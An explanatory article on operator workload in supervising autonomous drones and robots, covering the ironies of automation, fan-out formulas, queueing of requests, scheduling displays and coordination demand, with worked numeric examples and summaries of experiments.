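# Workload and time pressure in human supervision of autonomous agents

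## What supervising autonomous agents involves, and why automation can add work

In human supervision of autonomous agents, a person, called the operator, sets goals, machines pursue them for some time without further instructions, and the operator steps in when something goes wrong. The agents may be drones, ships, industrial robots or pieces of software. Much of the early thinking on the subject came from chemical plants and airliners, where one or two people watched over a single automatic process. When one operator supervises several agents, two of them can also need attention at the same time.

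Suppose one operator has four drones searching a stretch of coast. Each drone flies its own route and avoids obstacles by itself, so for most of an hour the operator does little but watch. Then the second drone loses its satellite position and begins to circle. A few seconds later, the fourth reports a shape in the water that may be a person, and it needs permission to leave its route and descend. With only one drone, the operator would deal with either problem in half a minute. With four, the operator has to choose which problem to open first, recall what that drone was doing, decide, send the instruction, and then start again with the other. Nobody is watching the first and third drones during that minute. The number of agents one person can supervise effectively, which researchers call fan-out, depends largely on how well such interruptions are handled.

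### The operator's job

Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, define supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides the job into functions. The operator plans what the agents should do and instructs them, which Sheridan calls programming. While they work, the operator monitors them, diagnoses any trouble and intervenes if necessary, and afterwards learns from what happened. In the coast search, the operator divides up the coastline, enters the routes and watches four video feeds. When the second drone starts circling, the operator finds out why, sends it home, and remembers for next time that satellite reception is poor under those cliffs. Apart from the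 occasional takeover, the operator does no flying, and nearly all the work is mental, with little for an onlooker to see.

The level of automation determines how much of each function the operator performs. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978, as a way to get some of the benefit of autonomy from machines that could not yet do the whole job alone. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts without regard to the human. Two arrangements from the middle of the scale matter most for supervision. Under management by consent, a drone stays on its route until the operator approves its descent. Under management by exception, it descends after, say, twenty seconds unless the operator vetoes the move. If the operator is busy with another drone and doesn't respond in time, the drone descends late under consent and without review under exception.

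Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. It can be high even when the person is doing nothing physical. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator sees that a drone is circling, understands that it has lost its position, and expects it to run short of fuel. The time budget for a decision is the time between when the decision is first needed and when it is too late to make it. If the circling drone must head home within four minutes to make it back, the operator's time budget is four minutes, even if other tasks also need attention.

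Experimenters often gauge workload by adding a secondary task, such as responding to tones. How well people do it shows how much attention the main task leaves free. Experimenters may instead use a questionnaire, most often NASA-TLX, on which people rate the workload of what they have just done on six scales.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is chiefly about chemical plants and other process industries, makes the classic argument that handing a function to a machine does not simply leave the person with one function fewer. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody has planned these remaining tasks as a job. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation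 makes people worse at both.

Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. The problem is deeper when the machine makes decisions. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it is made. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

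Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a novice, overshoot, and then have to correct the overshoot, which adds to the workload. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. Because something unusual has probably gone wrong with the plant, the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation has left them less skilled and more loaded.

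The right response to a failure depends on how much time is available. Bainbridge held that a failure that runs its course within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. If the process can run without intervention for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. Between these two cases, thoroughly drilled reactions may give the operator some extra time. The operator with the circling drone has time to work out the fault as long as no other drone is in trouble. A second request for help leaves less time for each drone, even though neither fault has become more urgent.

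*Ironies of Automation* is a review and an argument with no experiment of its own, and it offers less evidence on workload than its reputation might suggest. The most direct evidence is a study by the engineer A. R. Ephrath, cited from a talk at a 1980 symposium, in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without one because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's answer. Other studies in the review had mixed results. Ephrath and Laurence Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that an autopilot improved control in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge took this to suggest that aid is best used when workload is already high. Pilots in another 1981 study reported that with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply in abnormal outside conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself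 had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Operators may also reject help when it would be most useful, since H. W. Sinaiko observed in 1972 that people let a computer hand out assignments when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* extends the argument beyond process plants to office work in which AI agents do the tasks and a person monitors them.

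### Clumsy automation

The other early account comes from airline cockpits and pays more attention to timing. Earl Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced aircraft with computer screens and a flight management computer that could fly a programmed route. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* described less physical work but heavy demands on planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Total workload might rise or fall. Crews also spent less time looking out of the window near airports, where other traffic is densest.

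Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces workload in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones. *Clumsy Use of Technology*, by Woods, Dekker and colleagues, treats pilots' use of flight management computers as a standard example, in which the computers provide some of the expected benefits but also create new burdens.

*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reprints a pilot's incident report in which automation added work. A controller cleared an airliner to cross a point forty nautical miles west of a radio beacon at 27,000 feet. The captain and the first officer each had a favourite trick for getting the computer to start the descent early enough. The captain would tell it, falsely, that anti-icing would be on, while the first officer would enter a crossing point five miles short of the real one. While they debated and mis-programmed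 the computer, the aircraft stayed level. They finally descended using the ordinary autopilot controls and the speed brakes, at one stage losing 6,000 feet a minute, and crossed the point about 250 to 500 feet too high. Starting the descent was a simple action, but the crew had a fixed amount of time for it and used much of that time instructing the computer. The computer was not the only factor, since the pilot also mentioned a minor personality clash, and we cannot tell from one report how common such episodes are.

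Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, give a general reason to expect the work of dealing with automation to concentrate in busy periods. Under what they call the escalation principle, the more trouble there is in the underlying process, or the faster events move, the more monitoring, information and communication people need to cope, including communication with the machines. So if dealing with an automated agent takes effort, most of that effort is needed when the operator is busiest. One complaint they gathered from pilots, in paraphrase, was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had already noted that new demands cluster in busy, critical periods in fields well outside aviation. The workload grows further when the operator cannot tell what an agent is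 doing or will do next, a condition known as opacity, because finding out is another task.

The principle also applies to several agents, with little adjustment. Four drones may send no requests for an hour in calm weather, but a squall can cause all four to send one within the same minute.

### The work that automation saves

Automation usually saves work in routine operation, which is largely why organisations buy it. Cockpit automation helped airlines fly with two pilots where older jets had carried three. In experiments that compare degrees of automation, higher automation reduces workload more often than it increases it, though a fair number of experiments find no difference.

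In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), an experiment by researchers at the company Aptima, Florida Tech and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, 41 people each supervised four simulated drones through four five-minute missions. More than half had no drone experience. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets, which then had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the manual condition, the participant classified each target alone. In the advice condition, the drone suggested an answer, which the participant still had to enter. In the consent condition, the drone filled in the answer and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone classified and filed the target itself, and the participant could go back and correct it.

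NASA-TLX workload was significantly lower under consent and veto than under manual control or advice. Stress followed the same pattern, and participants identified more targets correctly. Advice brought no significant relief compared with manual control, even though the drones were right about 92 per cent of the time. One participant said it "still feels like manual" because each picture needed checking anyway. Ephrath had reported much the same some forty years earlier.

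Workload was not significantly lower under veto than under consent either. Each mission contained two targets that the drones had missed and, outside the manual condition, two that they had mislabelled. Under veto, participants left the most mislabels uncorrected and found fewer of the missed targets than in any other condition, including manual. Some of the apparent reduction in workload may therefore have come from participants checking less. The missions were also short, and no drone broke down or got lost, so the experiment measured the benefit of automation in routine operation and had little chance of detecting the added workload at peak times that Wiener described.

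In *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, Wiener, Chidester and colleagues (1991) had airline crews fly a simulated mission in either a traditional DC-9 or its highly automated derivative, the MD-88. The differences were mostly small, and where there were any, the DC-9 crews did better. Wiener had suspected that automation replaces many small errors with a few severe ones, but he later pointed out that the severity of errors did not differ significantly between the two aircraft.

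Automation can reduce an operator's average workload and still overload them at the busiest moments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of manual operation involves forty minutes of work, four of them in the busiest five minutes. Automation removes twenty-five minutes of work from the quiet periods and adds five minutes of programming and checking, two of them in the busiest five. The total falls to twenty minutes, but the busiest five minutes now contain six minutes of work. The operator might miss a decision during that period, yet might well report an improvement on a questionnaire at the end of the hour.

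The practical question is when automation adds more work than it saves, and over what period to compare the two. This is harder to answer with four drones, because the busiest five minutes for one can coincide with the busiest five for another.

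## How many independent agents one person can supervise

Published figures for fan-out vary widely. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier simulations in which one operator controlled one to twelve drones or one to eight ground vehicles. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) gives a range from two or three operators per robot to sixteen robots per operator. Much of the spread depends on how long each agent can run alone and how much of the operator's time it then needs. A short formula relates these two durations to fan-out for agents that are all alike and independent of each other, such as drones that each search their own stretch of coast.

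### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave an agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. Suppose an operator supervises search drones. Each can search for 180 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator needs 20 seconds to work out and send one. Each drone then takes up 20 of every 200 seconds of the operator's time, so an operator who did nothing else could keep ten drones going by attending to each in turn.

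The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), put this in general form. They called the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up its attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

If each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, ten robots fill it, so fan-out is one divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

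In the fan-out formula, NT/IT + 1, NT/IT is the number of agents that can run alone while the operator helps one, and the 1 is the agent they are helping. A car has almost no neglect time (NT), so its fan-out is about one.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) defines fan-out slightly differently, as activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after an instruction, including any progress it makes while the operator is still dealing with it. If a drone keeps searching during the 20 seconds of interaction, its activity time is 200 seconds and fan-out is again ten. If it hovers until the new instruction arrives, its activity time is 180 seconds and fan-out is nine, because one of the ten drones is always idle.

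A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but neither helps much by itself. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can neglect it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its target. They also imagined a robot that could run alone for a long time on instructions written in formal logic. Writing those instructions might take so long that the operator could supervise fewer of these robots than simpler ones.

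Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divided it into four parts: looking over all the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and entering the command. An operator with a single robot has nothing to pick and little to recall. If this extra work raises interaction time in a large team to 30 seconds per drone, fan-out in the example falls from ten to seven.

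### Wait time

An operator can keep ten drones going only if they need help at evenly spaced moments. In practice two will sometimes need it at once, and one of them has to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added wait time (WT), which is how long an agent that needs attention goes without it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If a drone waits 20 seconds on average, as long as the interaction itself takes, this gives 180/40 + 1, or 5.5 drones. The wait reduces the operator's apparent capacity by almost half.

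Cummings and Mitchell distinguish between agents that wait because the operator is busy with another agent and agents that wait because the operator, though free, has poor situation awareness and hasn't noticed that they need attention. In their simulation with four drones, most of the delay came from needs the operator hadn't noticed. Including the delays cut predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent.

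After turning to an agent, the operator needs further time to recall its situation and goal. Cummings and Mitchell counted this reorientation as part of interaction time. They could not measure it separately, because software can log when someone selects a drone but not when that person has finished reorienting.

The corrected formula can be rewritten as (NT + IT + WT) / (IT + WT), which is the length of a whole cycle divided by the time the agent spends waiting for help or receiving it. In the example, that is 220 seconds divided by 40. The formula therefore lowers fan-out as a penalty for time spent below the acceptable level. It does not measure how the operator's time is used up, since a drone in a queue takes none of it. Cummings and Mitchell offered it as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction. The formula is also circular, because the wait depends on the number of agents,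 which the formula is meant to calculate.

### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory can estimate how long agents will wait for a supervisor's attention, given the number of agents. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, treat the operator as a server, like the only clerk at a counter, and the robots' requests as jobs. In the simplest version, requests arrive at random, and the time needed to handle each one varies randomly around an average.

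Each drone in the example sends one request every 200 seconds, and each request takes 20 seconds on average. With n drones, the operator's utilisation, meaning the fraction of working time in which they are busy, is n/10. The mean time from request to resolution is then

IT / (1 − utilisation) = 20 / (1 − n/10) seconds

This comes to about 33 seconds for four drones, 67 for seven and 200 for nine. Going from seven drones to nine adds more than two minutes, compared with about half a minute for going from four to seven. An operator who is busy 90 per cent of the time has little idle time to clear a backlog, so one slow request delays many later ones. At seven drones, utilisation reaches 70 per cent, the level beyond which several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found significantly worse performance.

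The formula overstates the delay, because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate no matter how many drones are already waiting. A drone that is waiting for help sends no new requests. Sycara and Lewis regard a closed queue, which takes this into account, as the more realistic model. The difference is small for a small team and very large for a big one:

| Drones | Mean time to resolution if requests keep arriving | Mean time to resolution if waiting drones send no new requests |
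|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 s | 27 s |
| 5 | 40 s | 30 s |
| 7 | 67 s | 39 s |
| 9 | 200 s | 52 s |
| 10 | grows without limit | 60 s |

Each of these times is the sum of wait time and interaction time, so they can go into the corrected fan-out formula. If requests keep arriving, the formula gives a limit of 5.5 drones for a team of five and 4.6 for a team of six, so the operator can supervise at most five. With the closed queue, the maximum is six. Both are well below ten, even though this operator notices every request immediately.

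Each drone added to the closed queue makes all the others wait a little longer, so the queue also has no sudden breaking point. This fits the experiments that Sycara and Lewis cite, in which performance per robot declined smoothly as teams grew, even at the fan-out limit.

Similar queues form when people support hospital delivery robots. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated deliveries and found that the time people spent supporting the robots rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to between 96 and 100 with four, slightly less than proportionally. With two robots under one of the control schemes, requests for support waited almost two minutes on average. Late deliveries were more common with every robot fleet in the comparison than with human porters alone, though the increase was only 0.37 percentage points for that two-robot fleet. The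 paper attributes the result to human support and queues rather than to robots running out of power.

How often agents ask for help is partly a design choice. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which two coding agents both need an answer from the same person. The first is compiling daily sales figures and asks which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. If it could have found the answer itself, its question may hold up another that only the person can answer. But asking early lets the agent continue with other parts of the task while it waits. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes reducing the whole team's idle time by having each robot decide whether to join the queue or carry on alone, taking into account how serious a failure would be if it gets no help.

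### Tests of the fan-out models

Olsen and Wood tested their formula in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. In the first full test, eight people competed for prizes in a series of races. Each person had eighteen robots, more than anyone was likely to use, and the experimenters measured fan-out as the average number moving at any moment. There were three types of robot, all with the same controls. The simplest drove straight towards a goal and stopped at the first obstacle, the second bounced off obstacles, and the third planned a path around everything within sensor range.

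Olsen and Wood could not time interaction, because it happens largely in the operator's head, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. All three types of robot used the same interface, so the calculated times should be about the same if the formula was right. Fan-out rose from 1.5 for the simplest robots to 2.9 for the second type and 5.1 for the planners, while the calculated interaction times were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9, with no significant difference. The similar times support the formula, although a test with eight people could easily miss a modest difference. When the maze had fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planners reached 9.1.

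Further races showed where the formula fails. When a smaller display forced people to scroll, calculated interaction time rose by 46 per cent for the simplest robots but only by about a quarter for the others. In another test, speeding up the bouncing robots lowered fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6 and calculated interaction time from 3.5 to 2.5, although neither the robots' intelligence nor the interface had changed. Olsen and Wood attribute this to people spending less time monitoring and switching between robots when fewer are active. An interaction time measured with a small team of robots is therefore too short for a large one.

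Fan-out also depends on the people and the task. In Olsen and Wood's early trials, some participants paid a flat rate made little effort, and fan-out was much higher in races with prizes. When all the robots started in one corner, they got in each other's way and people used few of them. The simulated robots never crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would real ones.

In the experiment reported in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009), 64 people each supervised simulated teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles. They had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up, destroying any vehicles still inside. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six vehicles, with no significant gain from six to eight. But teams of four lost more vehicles than teams of two, and teams of six lost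 more than teams of four. The experiment's score gave equal weight to objects collected and vehicles lost, and a different weighting could have changed the best team size. For example, six vehicles may be too many if a vehicle costs far more than an object is worth.

The same researchers argued that average neglect and interaction times are not enough to predict performance. They used records of the missions to estimate how each vehicle's situation changed with and without help, how long the operator took to choose the next vehicle, and which one they chose. A simulation built from these estimates reproduced the number of objects collected almost exactly but slightly overestimated losses in the larger teams. Such a simulation is more informative than a single fan-out figure, but it requires detailed data from people already using the system or a similar one.

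More recently, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can run alone with how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and their new model was more accurate.

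In the coast search, an operator who doesn't trust the drones might return to each one after 90 seconds, although it could have run for 180. If every visit still takes 20 seconds, the operator has time for only 5.5 drones. If the operator trusts the drones enough to leave each one for six minutes, each then spends up to three minutes waiting for help without anyone knowing. Olsen and Wood found in 2004 that people stepped in early, which made neglect times measured without an operator far too long.

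*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed in a different test setting that the new model is more accurate. Perkins (2025) reports the same advantage across three experiments in a doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*. A more capable robot therefore may not raise fan-out much until the operator has learned how long to leave it alone.

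In the simulations of *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest team a person could manage always equalled or exceeded the simple fan-out figure. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two may be compatible because they need not refer to the same standard. In the closed queue above, an operator with ten drones is busy only about 83 per cent of the time, so an eleventh drone would increase the total amount of searching but make every drone wait longer. A team can therefore exceed fan-out if only the total matters, but a drone over the sea may not have enough fuel for the extra wait.

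All these figures assume that the operator deals with agents one at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that a single command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them and so raises fan-out. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Perkins found that group commands make it harder to see what individual agents are doing and to direct them. By contrast, US civil aviation rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time unless they have a waiver.

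### The order of requests

When several agents are waiting, the order in which the operator helps them affects the average wait even if the total work stays the same. Suppose three drones need 60, 20 and 10 seconds of help. If the operator takes them in that order, they wait 0, 60 and 80 seconds, an average of 47. If the operator works from the shortest job to the longest, the waits are 0, 10 and 30 seconds, an average of 13. But shortest-job-first makes the drone with the longest job wait the most, and that drone may also have the least fuel.

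Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* presents a rule, based on short processing times, for ordering the robots that need an operator's attention. With simulated operators, the rule reduced robots' downtime compared with existing scheduling methods. Real operators have gained less from good ordering. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments in which people used a team of robots to search a simulated office building for victims. The robots followed set routes. When something went wrong with a robot, the operator had to steer it by hand to the next point on its route.

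In the first experiment, from 2011, thirty people supervised six robots in 15-minute sessions. They had either no alarms, an open list of all the robots in trouble, or a first-in-first-out display that showed each failed robot only after they had dealt with the previous one. People with the open list were quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view, even though all the failures were equally hard to fix and the order should not have mattered. Their delays totaled about 1,300 seconds per session, compared with about 1,550 in the other two conditions. The three conditions did not differ significantly in the area searched, the number of victims found or NASA-TLX workload.

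*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra, 2012) first reported the second experiment, in which another thirty people supervised eight robots. This time there were four kinds of failure, and some took longer to fix than others. One display showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair time, which in theory gets the most repairs done. The experiment compared this display with the open list and with first-in-first-out.

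None of the three displays was best on every measure. First-in-first-out led to the most false reports of victims, an average of 2 per session against 1.2 with shortest-job-first and 1.1 with the open list. But people using it missed the fewest victims who had appeared on camera, 11 compared with 13 and 15 for the other displays. Sycara and Lewis report that people recovered fewer failed robots with first-in-first-out, though the difference was borderline. Shortest-job-first was never the worst, but the number of victims found did not differ between the displays.

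The open list lets the operator choose, and the operator may know things that the display does not take into account. Choosing also takes work, which may explain why people given the open list missed more victims. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports that they also rated their frustration higher, although overall workload ratings did not differ.

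That paper also examined why a prescribed order had helped less than the theory predicted. People who chose their own order moved between robots that were, on average, about as far apart as those in the prescribed order. This suggests that the shortfall did not arise because the display sent people from one end of the building to the other, making them get their bearings again each time. The researchers also proposed that people switch tasks less efficiently when they have not chosen the moment or the new task, but they did not test this directly.

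The evidence for shortest-job-first is moderately favourable. *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control* (2018), a later comparison with the open list, allowed for automation that was sometimes wrong and found that shortest-job-first gave stable performance. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022), Cai, Dahiya and colleagues planned in advance which tasks the operator would take over and in what order. Computing the best plan took about five minutes for three robots with fifteen tasks each, so they also developed a faster approximate method. They tested it only in simulation, with known task times and an operator who follows the plan exactly.

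### Spare capacity

Operators can also keep waits short by supervising fewer agents than they could. In the closed queue, a request waits about 10 seconds for the operator's attention with five drones and about 32 seconds with nine. An operator with five drones also has more time to handle a squall or an unusually difficult fault.

Whetten and colleagues (2010) compared people who supervised a team of robots alone with people who shared the same team with a partner. The 48 participants used the robots to search for bombs inside simulated buildings and, in one condition, for mines outside them. With a partner, each person handled over a third fewer robots. In the condition with mines, people with a partner also answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 per cent less time pressure.

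The experiment shows that the pairs had attention to spare, but not that it made them better at finding mines. People working alone found 28 mines on average, and pairs found about 30 between them. Whetten and colleagues suggest that the task limited how many mines people found, since most lay around the building entrances and the rest were scattered and hard to find.

The researchers then used a simulation to test what spare attention could achieve. Each agent's performance rose steadily while the operator attended to it and fell steadily afterwards. Like the drones in the example, the agents needed attention for a tenth of the time, which gives a fan-out of ten. An operator with ten agents reached each one just as its performance fell to the minimum. An operator with fewer agents could return to each one sooner and keep its performance higher. The team as a whole performed best when the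 operator supervised five agents, half the maximum. Two operators with five agents each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication between them.

Whetten and colleagues caution that the 50 per cent figure depends on the model's assumptions. The simulated operator made no mistakes and lost no time switching between agents. Mistakes and switching delays would probably make spare capacity more valuable. But the model also assumed that attention always improves an agent that is below its peak. A drone flying its route correctly may gain nothing from an early visit, so an operator whose drones are all on course might do better to take on a sixth drone.

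## When agents depend on each other

The fan-out formula suits drones that search separate stretches of coast, because helping one doesn't affect the others. But four drones flying side by side to search adjacent strips of water are interdependent, meaning that what one does changes what another must know or do. If the operator sends the second drone off to inspect something floating, its strip goes unsearched. The operator then has to widen the tracks of the first and third drones to close the gap, and narrow them again when the second drone returns, so one inspection takes five instructions.

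People who work together handle much of the demand of coordination by adjusting to each other. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) notes that people switch to ways of coordinating that take less effort when they are busy and to more thorough ones when they have time. Robots are less able to adjust, so coordinating with them is more rigid and takes more of the person's attention.

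Kaminka and Elmaliach (2004) point out in *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams* that when one robot in a closely coordinated team gets stuck, others soon need help too, so a single fault produces several requests. The operator also has to watch the robots' positions relative to each other, which are hard to work out from separate camera views. Meanwhile the other robots stand idle, because their next move depends on how the operator deals with the stuck one. A minute's wait can therefore idle all three robots in a formation of three, whereas in a queue of independent drones it idles only the drone that is waiting.

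### How the operator's effort grows

Sycara and Lewis sort tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the size of the team. They borrow notation from computer science, where O(n) describes a program whose running time grows in proportion to its input size n.

In O(1) tasks, the operator's effort stays the same however many agents there are. For example, the operator draws a search area on a map, and the drones divide it among themselves. In O(n) tasks, such as setting a route for each drone or approving each target, every agent adds the same amount of work. The fan-out formula describes this case. In O(>n) tasks, the effort grows faster than the number of agents. Examples include timing several drones' routes for a synchronised attack and pushing a box with two robots. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other robot push the opposite corner,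 and then the first needs attention again.

A task's complexity class depends on the available commands as well as on the agents. Searching a bay with four drones is an O(1) task if they can divide the bay themselves and an O(n) task if the operator assigns each drone its own part. It may become O(>n) if the operator has to manually keep the parts adjoining. Sycara and Lewis present the classes as a hypothesis about how effort grows and did not measure that growth.

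The earlier example, with 180 seconds of neglect time and 20 of interaction time, can illustrate the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each interaction has a 10 per cent chance of requiring a 20-second follow-up on each of the other drones. With n drones, the operator's utilisation is

(n/10) × (1 + 0.1(n − 1))

The first factor is the utilisation for independent drones, and the second adds the follow-ups. In the last column of the table, each follow-up can also trigger more follow-ups at the same rate, as happens with the box.

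| Drones | Utilisation if drones are independent | Utilisation with follow-ups | Utilisation if follow-ups trigger more follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 52% | 57% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 83% |
| 6 | 60% | 90% | 120% |
| 7 | 70% | 112% | 175% |

A figure above 100 per cent means work arrives faster than the operator can do it, so drones wait longer and the operator skips some follow-ups. The theoretical maximum falls from ten drones to six, or to five if follow-ups trigger more follow-ups. With four drones, the operator might barely notice the interdependence, so a trial with a small team can give a misleading idea of how a larger one will work.

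The supervisor's workload depends heavily on how many other agents each agent affects. The illustration assumes that any drone can create work on any other. If the seven drones fly in a line and each affects only its immediate neighbours, utilisation is 82 per cent instead of 112. The effort then grows roughly in proportion to the number of drones, as it does when they are independent, but at a higher rate. A designer who can't remove interdependence can still reduce the workload by limiting how many others each agent affects.

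### Coordination demand

To measure this extra work, Jijun Wang and Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect-time model in 2007. They divided an agent's neglect time (NT) into two parts. Occupied time (OT) is the time the operator spends on other agents to keep them in step with this one. The rest is free time (FT). Coordination demand (CD) is occupied time as a share of neglect time:

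CD = OT / NT = 1 − FT / NT

Coordination demand is 0 if the agent is independent and 1 if the operator has no free time between interactions with it. With seven drones in the illustration, each interaction leads to an average of 12 seconds of follow-ups during the 180 seconds of neglect time, so coordination demand is only about 0.07. This still raises utilisation from 70 to 112 per cent, because the operator has to meet the same demand for every drone.

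A related measure, team attention demand, adds interaction time to both the numerator and denominator. For each drone in the illustration, it is (12 + 20) / (180 + 20), or 16 per cent, which gives the total of 112 per cent for seven drones.

Wang and Lewis tested the measure with 14 people who had never controlled robots before. Each person used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway, in three sessions of eight minutes. In one session, they steered both robots by hand. In the other two, they could also set waypoints, places for a robot to drive to by itself. One of these sessions used two identical robots, and the other paired one robot of that type with a less capable, three-wheeled model. Participants were to work on a secondary matching task whenever they had time to spare from the robots.

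No operator managed any of the secondary task while steering by hand, so coordination demand was 1. The task made this likely, since the box stopped as soon as the operator neglected both robots. With waypoints, both robots could move at once and operators had some free time. The mixed pair took significantly more of their attention than the matched pair, and its robots bumped into the box more often. Coordination demand for the more capable robot was also higher when its partner was the weaker model. For the weaker robot, the difference from the matched pair was of borderline significance.

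The two robots in the mixed pair did not differ significantly in coordination demand, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to participants' different strategies. Some gave both robots new waypoints every time. Others gave the faster robot shorter paths, or gave both robots equal paths and went back to the slower one more often. One participant's coordination demand fell from 0.17 with the matched pair to 0.11 with the mixed pair, apparently because that person settled for a rougher result. The measure records how much an operator coordinated, which may be less than the task needed.

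In most practical tasks, robots depend on each other less than they do when moving a box together. *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008) therefore applied the measure to a simulated search for victims in damaged buildings. Each of 19 participants had three explorers, which could map their surroundings with a laser but had no camera, and three inspectors, which had only a camera. Participants could mark a victim only if an inspector saw the victim in an area that an explorer had already mapped. They did the task for 15 minutes in each of three conditions. The explorers' lasers had a range of 20 metres in the first condition and 5 metres in the other two. In the third condition, each explorer also automatically followed an inspector, so the robots worked as three subteams.

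With automatic following, coordination demand for the inspectors was far lower than in the second condition, and people spent less time controlling robots. They also found more victims, though this difference was borderline, but did not explore more of the building. Twelve of the 19 people thought the automatic cooperation had improved their performance, and two thought it had made things worse.

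More puzzlingly, coordination demand for the explorers was higher with the longer, 20-metre laser range. A longer range gives the inspectors more freedom, so it ought to make the task easier, and people did find more victims and explore more of the building with it. They instructed the explorers less often but took longer each time, probably because they laid out longer paths. A measure that counted interactions instead of seconds would have shown lower demand with the longer range.

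The researchers expected people with lower coordination demand to find more victims, but there was no such relationship. They suggest that choosing where to search, which the measure does not capture, mattered more. Some low values also came from neglect. In one typical session, coordination demand was 0.185 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors, partly because the participant ignored some of the six robots while attending to others. Coordination demand can show where an operator's time goes, and unusual values helped the researchers find sessions in which a robot had got stuck or been forgotten. There is little evidence so far that coordination demand predicts how well a team will do.

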